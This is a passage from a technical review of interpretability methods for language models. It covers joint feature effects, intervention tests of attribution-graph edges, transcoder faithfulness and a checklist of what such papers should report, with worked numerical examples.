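The paper also compares its score with Shapley–Taylor indices, an established measure of joint effects. For a pair of features, the index averages the mixed difference over many choices of which other features are present. The time needed to calculate it exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas the crosscoder score needs one term per feature. In the second layer, deleting contributions according to either measure affected performance similarly. Training with the penalty also moved much of the Shapley–Taylor total from pairs to single features. This supports the penalty, but it doesn't show that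 the two measures rank individual pairs similarly.

The score came out of an attempt to prove limits on a model's loss without running the model on every input. The proof approximates each layer by adding up the effects of single features, and the interactions are part of the resulting error. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error limit after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error at layer } l,$$

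where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. With four layers that each add an error of 1 and magnify by 3, the limit grows from 1 to 4, 13 and 40. In practice, the proof gives a meaningful limit for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, where the errors are too large for the limit to say anything useful. The method also has no score yet for normalization.

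### What additive and pairwise models leave unexplained

Ma and colleagues, who removed subsets of a prompt's 16 most active SAE features, also tested how much pair terms improve the predictions. They predict the behaviour $g(S)$ from the set $S$ of features that remain:

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} \theta_{ij}.$$

The additive model uses only the first two terms, and the pairwise model uses all three. Both are fit on 256 subsets and tested on another 128. The residual is the share of variance that each model leaves unexplained.

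A strong interaction can leave only a small residual. In the example $h = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the four possible subsets of inputs give outputs of 6, 0, 0 and 0. The best additive model starts from −1.5 and credits each input with 3, so it is wrong by 1.5 on every subset, but it still explains two thirds of the variance. Since even a pure AND leaves a residual of only one third, the residuals of 1.5% to 8.2% that Ma and colleagues found across 18 combinations of late layers and tasks are less negligible than they look.

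The residuals are often much larger in early layers, as their results on choosing a greater number show.

| Model | Layer | Left by additive model | Left by pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 9 | 20% | 8% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 17 | 14% | 9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 22 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 29 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 | 32% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16 | 13% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21 | 5.6% | 1.5% |
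| Llama-3.1 8B | 27 | 21% | 5% |

Early features pass through more of the model before they reach the output, which probably explains much of the pattern. Random rotations of the SAE directions showed a similar fall from early to late layers on three other tasks, so the fall isn't specific to the SAE features. But the fall isn't steady, and in Llama the residual rose again at layer 27.

Adding pair terms recovered most of what the additive model missed in all but two rows of the table. The pairwise model also ranked unseen subsets by their effect better than the additive model in all 18 late-layer combinations. Replacing the pair terms with the same number of randomly chosen triples gave worse predictions in every case, so the improvement isn't just due to having more coefficients. The size of the pairwise residual is less certain, since it changed by about a fifth when the fit used 256 subsets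 instead of 224.

Joint effects were much stronger when Ma and colleagues added features to steer a model. They applied 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B in 1,024 combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. This may be partly because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, so small changes can add up without affecting accuracy until one of them changes the top answer.

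In five of the 14 subject areas, the pairwise model also did worse than the additive model. In law, it left 93% of the variance unexplained, compared with 77% for the additive model. Adding pair terms can't make the best possible fit worse, so these failures come from estimating 137 coefficients from 512 combinations, each scored on only 100 questions per subject.

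## Checking the measured interactions by intervention

An edge predicts how a downstream feature would change if an upstream one changed. We can test this by changing the upstream feature and measuring the downstream one, but we have to do it in the original model. Mazur and colleagues point out that an attribution graph agrees by definition with the replacement model it came from, so a test in the replacement model would pass even if the original model worked differently.

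### The procedure

1. Calculate the prediction first. If the edge is $E$ and the intervention multiplies the source's activation by $M$, the target's pre-activation should change by $(M - 1)E$. Removing the source ($M = 0$) should therefore lower it by $E$. If other features lie between the two, add the paths through them.
2. Run the original model on the text and record the target's pre-activation and activation.
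3. Run it again with the source changed. For a per-layer transcoder, add $(M - 1)\,a_s d_s$ to the output of the source's MLP at the source's token position.
4. Record the target again with the same encoder.
5. Compare the predicted and measured changes in sign and size.
6. Repeat with random pairs of features from the whole range of predicted strengths, including pairs with a prediction near zero.

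Testing only strong edges can reveal false alarms but not missed interactions, which appear only among pairs where the graph predicts no effect.

Describing the agreement takes more than one number. Suppose the predicted changes for four pairs are 4, 2, 1 and −0.5. The normalized squared error below is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and measured changes, divided by the sum of the squared measured changes, so always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

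| Measured changes | Signs that match | Rank correlation of absolute sizes | Normalized squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5, −0.25 (all half as large) | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 1, 0.5 (one wrong sign) | 75% | 1 | 0.05 |

The rank correlation is perfect in both rows, but the predictions in the first row have errors as large as the effects. In the second row, the graph shows one feature inhibiting a target that it actually excites.

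### Features that write to several layers

Changing a cross-layer feature is harder because it writes to many MLP outputs. Subtracting its vector at every layer during a forward pass can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 to each of the MLP outputs of layers 1 and 2, and in the original model layer 2 produces its 1 in response to layer 1. Subtracting the feature at layer 1 already removes layer 2's contribution. Subtracting it at layer 2 as well takes that layer's output to −1, so the total falls by 3 instead of 2.

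Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a last layer $e$ and set the MLP outputs up to that layer to values computed in advance:

$$y'_\ell = y_\ell + (M - 1)\,a_s\, d_s^{(\ell)} \qquad \text{for } \ell_s \le \ell \le e.$$

Here $y_\ell$ is the MLP output on the unmodified run. The MLPs in the range can't respond to the change, so no effect is counted twice. After layer $e$, the model's own MLPs run normally on the altered stream.

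The choice of $e$ determines what the test can show. Suppose feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C. If the range ends just before B, the change in B is almost certain to match the edge from A to B, because the patch adds A's vectors and B's encoder reads them through frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues say that their experiments "nearly" force direct edges to come out right. The informative result is whether C changes too. If the range extends past the layers where B writes, B's activation still changes, but it no longer affects C because the MLP outputs in those layers have preset values.

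That makes a sweep over $e$ informative. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features such as "say _A", which begin at layer 13. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the patch covered more intermediate steps. In their other interventions on this prompt, they ended the patch at the layer that suppressed the answer most. The largest of many results tends to overstate the typical effect, so publishing the whole sweep is better.

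Iterative patching lets the features inside the range respond by recomputing them layer by layer with the transcoder, then puts the resulting stream back into the original model. This includes knock-on effects, but only as the transcoder computes them, and each round of encoding and decoding can add errors. Constrained patching is therefore the better check on an edge, while iterative patching is more useful for estimating a feature's full effect according to the replacement model.

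### How far to move the feature

Ameisen and colleagues often had to push feature activations well below zero, rather than just remove the features, to change the model's answer. Their standard setting was $M = -1$, which replaces each activation with its negative. This had only a minor effect on the acronym for the single-feature "say _A" group, so they used $M = -5$ there. When they added a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often gave it a much higher activation than it normally reaches.

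They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, for example because other features do the same job. That is plausible, but an edge that is too large would produce the same result. If removing a feature has a tenth of the predicted effect, a strong response at $M = -5$ shows only that the direction can influence the answer and doesn't confirm the prediction.

The prediction also has to assume the same intervention as the experiment. *FlyHack* (2026) tests attribution methods on a visual model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of connections between real neurons. The paper has exact results for each individual connection in 20 combinations of model and behaviour. The methods ranked the important connections highly whether the reference was zero, an average value or a contrasting input. But the sizes of the predicted effects were meaningful only for the intervention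 the method assumed.

A mismatch of this kind weakens the largest published test. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports 36,000 interventions on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using edges between residual-stream features at four layers. Each edge weight is a slope multiplied by the source feature's activation, but the intervention added a vector of length 1 regardless of that activation. Even in a perfectly linear model, two edges with the same slope and source activations of 1 and 10 would have the same measured effect but weights that differ tenfold, so the correlation between weights and effects would fall short of 1. The mismatch doesn't affect whether their signs agree, because the activations are positive.

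It is sensible to try at least two intervention sizes, changing the feature's activation by a small fraction and removing it completely. The small change tests the slope, and complete removal tests how much the feature matters on this text. Fixed steps, such as subtracting 1 in the test on Jacobian SAEs, are harder to interpret because they are tiny for some features and enormous for others.

### What the correlations cover

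| Test | Intervention | Features or edges tested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Removal, attention fixed | Every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts | Spearman 0.72 |
| Mazur and colleagues, image features | Removal at one position, attention free | 30 influential features in each of 51 graphs | Spearman 0.68, Pearson 0.77 |
| Mazur and colleagues, text features | Removal at one position, attention free | 30 influential features in each of 35 graphs | Spearman 0.55, Pearson 0.74 |
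| *Turn-Averaged SAEs* | Adding a vector of length 1 | 40 strongest edges per graph, 300 conversations | Nearly 100% of signs |

The Spearman correlation compares ranks, and the Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The first three rows compare measured effects with graph influence, which adds up the absolute strengths of all paths between two features. These comparisons can't show whether the signs are right, or whether an effect is as large as the strength of its edge.

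To get the correlation of 0.72, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature with constrained patching over its own layer and the next two. They divided the change in each downstream feature by its original activation and took the absolute value. Few pairs had a high predicted influence and no effect, or a low predicted influence and a large effect. But the patch almost guarantees agreement on direct edges within those layers. It also blocks some of the indirect paths that the influence score includes, which lowers the correlation. Separate correlations for nearby and distant pairs would be easier to interpret.

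They also removed each feature on 20 prompts and measured how far the model's predictions moved. A feature's graph influence on the output best predicted the size of this change, followed by its direct edge to the output. Activation alone was the worst predictor. It is a useful comparison because, even without a graph, one might expect strongly active features to matter.

Mazur and colleagues' test is harder in one respect, because the rest of the image generator runs normally after the removal. Each graph gives 870 ordered pairs of features. Spearman correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Strong pairs followed the prediction fairly well, but weaker pairs with similar predicted influence could have effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. This explains why the Pearson correlations, which depend mostly on the largest effects, are higher than the Spearman correlations.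 It also makes the order of the weaker edges in a graph unreliable.

None of these tests used random pairs. Mazur and colleagues tested the most influential features in graphs from their own case studies, and the turn-averaged test used only the strongest edges. The correlations in the turn-averaged test fell as conversations grew longer, which the paper attributes to higher-order effects that the slopes omit.

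### Effects that should be absent

Any large enough change can disrupt a model's answer, so it helps to test what should stay the same according to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In their graph, a path from "sport" and a path from "Michael Jordan" meet at "basketball". Suppressing the features on either path greatly weakened the answer but affected the features on the other path much less, which supports the claim that the paths run in parallel.

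*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) compares two graphs for the same prompt. One explains the next token and the other the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the stream. For a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered its score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the token's graph always changed the token and lowered the probe's score by less than 1.

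The separation was less clean for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the features specific to the probe changed the token on 25% of prompts, and in Llama-3.2-1B it had almost no effect on the probe's score. Features in layers after the probe can't affect its score, so a fair comparison should leave them out. Because Palit and colleagues removed whole groups of features, the results are stronger evidence for the choice of features than for any particular edge.

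Changing features chosen from a graph should also work better than changing features chosen by a simpler method. Mazur and colleagues tested this by trying to overcome a colour prior, an image generator's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together with the target feature. It also corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. Annotators labelled the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

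### Fixed attention and compensating heads

Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed during their interventions. A feature that acts only by redirecting attention therefore has both an edge and a measured effect of zero, so the prediction and the measurement agree even though both miss the feature's effect.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose value is 2, the source feature contributes half of that value, and the other positions contribute nothing. The head's output is 1.8. With attention fixed, removing the source feature lowers the output by 0.9, to 0.9, as the frozen edge predicts. If the removal also reduces the attention weight to 0.5, the output is only 0.5. The full effect is then 1.3, and the test with fixed attention misses 0.4 of it.

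Running each intervention twice, once with attention fixed and once with it free, shows the difference. The effect isn't necessarily larger when attention is free, because later heads can compensate for a change, as they seem to do in the "Aunt Sally" example. Kamath and colleagues call this the "hydra head" effect.

Suppose a head contributes 3 to a feature, and a later head contributes 2 only when the first one is silenced. Silencing the first head then lowers the feature by a net 1. If the later head's attention is frozen, silencing the first head lowers the feature by 3, which is what it contributed on the original run. A small effect when nothing is frozen is therefore weak evidence that a head was unimportant. Freezing other heads one group at a time can show which ones compensate.

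### Mechanistic faithfulness

The tests so far check whether particular predictions hold. Mechanistic faithfulness is the broader requirement that the replacement model reach its outputs by the same steps as the original. Olah compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps. Olah sees some reason for optimism because each transcoder has to predict the model's real activations after a single nonlinear step, and two sorting programs that had to match after every step would probably be the same program.

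Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both models and comparing how their activations responded. They changed an upstream feature, added a feature's encoder vector to the stream, or added a random vector. They kept the reconstruction errors constant and froze attention in both models, so the models matched exactly before the change. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

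Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of $2(1 - 0.8) = 0.4$. So the error after one layer is about what the difference in direction alone would produce.

A cosine of 0.8 may still be weak evidence that the two models' MLPs respond alike if the comparison includes the whole residual stream, which carries a change forward in both models. Suppose the carried-over part has length 1, and each model's MLP adds a response of length 0.5 at right angles to both the carried-over part and the other model's response. The cosine is $1/1.25 = 0.8$ and the error is 0.4, although the MLP responses point in unrelated directions. Subtracting the carried-over part before comparing would give a stricter test.

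The errors compounded in later layers. The directions diverged gradually, while the sizes could become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Per-layer transcoders gave similar directions and a smaller squared error after one layer, but the errors then grew slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders than in cross-layer transcoders.

Many of the case studies succeeded because they mostly changed groups of features by large amounts and checked only whether other groups went up or down. Ameisen and colleagues describe this validation as very coarse. A graph can pass it even if the sizes of most individual effects are wrong.

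Other tests of transcoders give mixed results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. On these outputs, an SAE's reconstruction error was 3.8 times a transcoder's, and the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher for the transcoder. This is good evidence for transcoders over SAEs when the true computation is sparse, but the computation in ordinary MLPs may not be. The comparison also tests only what the features write, not what activates them.

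The cosine of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski found between transcoder and MLP slopes is compatible with the 0.8, since it covers every input direction and leaves out the residual connection. They also intervened on transcoder features that match single neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of arithmetic features of this kind cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while other features that wrote to the same directions had no strong effect.

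Interventions can also help when two transcoders give different steps. In the Copenhagen example, only the per-layer graph shows the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features. We could suppress the Denmark features in a middle layer of the original model and see whether the later Copenhagen features weaken. If they do, the model uses the chain and the cross-layer transcoder has left it out. If they don't, the per-layer graph has probably added steps that the model doesn't use.

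*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar disagreement over how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart and makes the prediction look like pure memorisation. Steering the per-layer features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This shows that the model can use these directions to choose a verb form, but not that the rest of the per-layer graph is right.

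### What to report

A paper on feature interactions should state the items in the first column. The other columns give the failures each item helps detect and their usual symptoms.

| State | Possible failure | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary type, size, sparsity and reconstruction error | The features miss part of the computation | Error nodes supply much of a target's input |
| Encoder or decoder reading | Overlapping decoder vectors | The decoder reading changes but the activation doesn't |
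| Activation or pre-activation | A swap at the TopK cutoff | The activation jumps while the pre-activation barely moves |
| Linearization point and size of the change | Curvature or saturation | Small steps match the prediction but removal doesn't |
| Patched layers, with the full sweep | Double counting | The effect outgrows the prediction as the range widens |
| Patched layers, with the full sweep | Preset MLP outputs block indirect effects | The effect shrinks once the range covers the intermediate features |
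| Fixed or free attention | Effects through attention patterns | Predictions hold with attention fixed and fail with it free |
| Fixed or free attention | Compensation by later heads | The effect grows when the other heads' attention is fixed |
| Single or joint removal | Joint effects | Removing two features together doesn't give the sum of their separate effects |
| Signs and sizes as well as correlations | Wrong scale or wrong sign | The rank correlation is high but the error is large or signs disagree |
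| Choice of prompts and pairs, including failed attempts | Selection of favourable cases | Agreement falls sharply on random pairs |
| Number of tokens behind each average | Cancellation or too little data | The mean is near zero but the mean absolute value isn't, or a new sample changes the ranking |
| Agreement at several depths | The substitute uses another mechanism | Agreement fades with depth, or suppressing a step missing from the graph changes the answer |
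| Results on a re-initialized model | The sparsity comes from the dictionary | Random weights give equally sparse connections |
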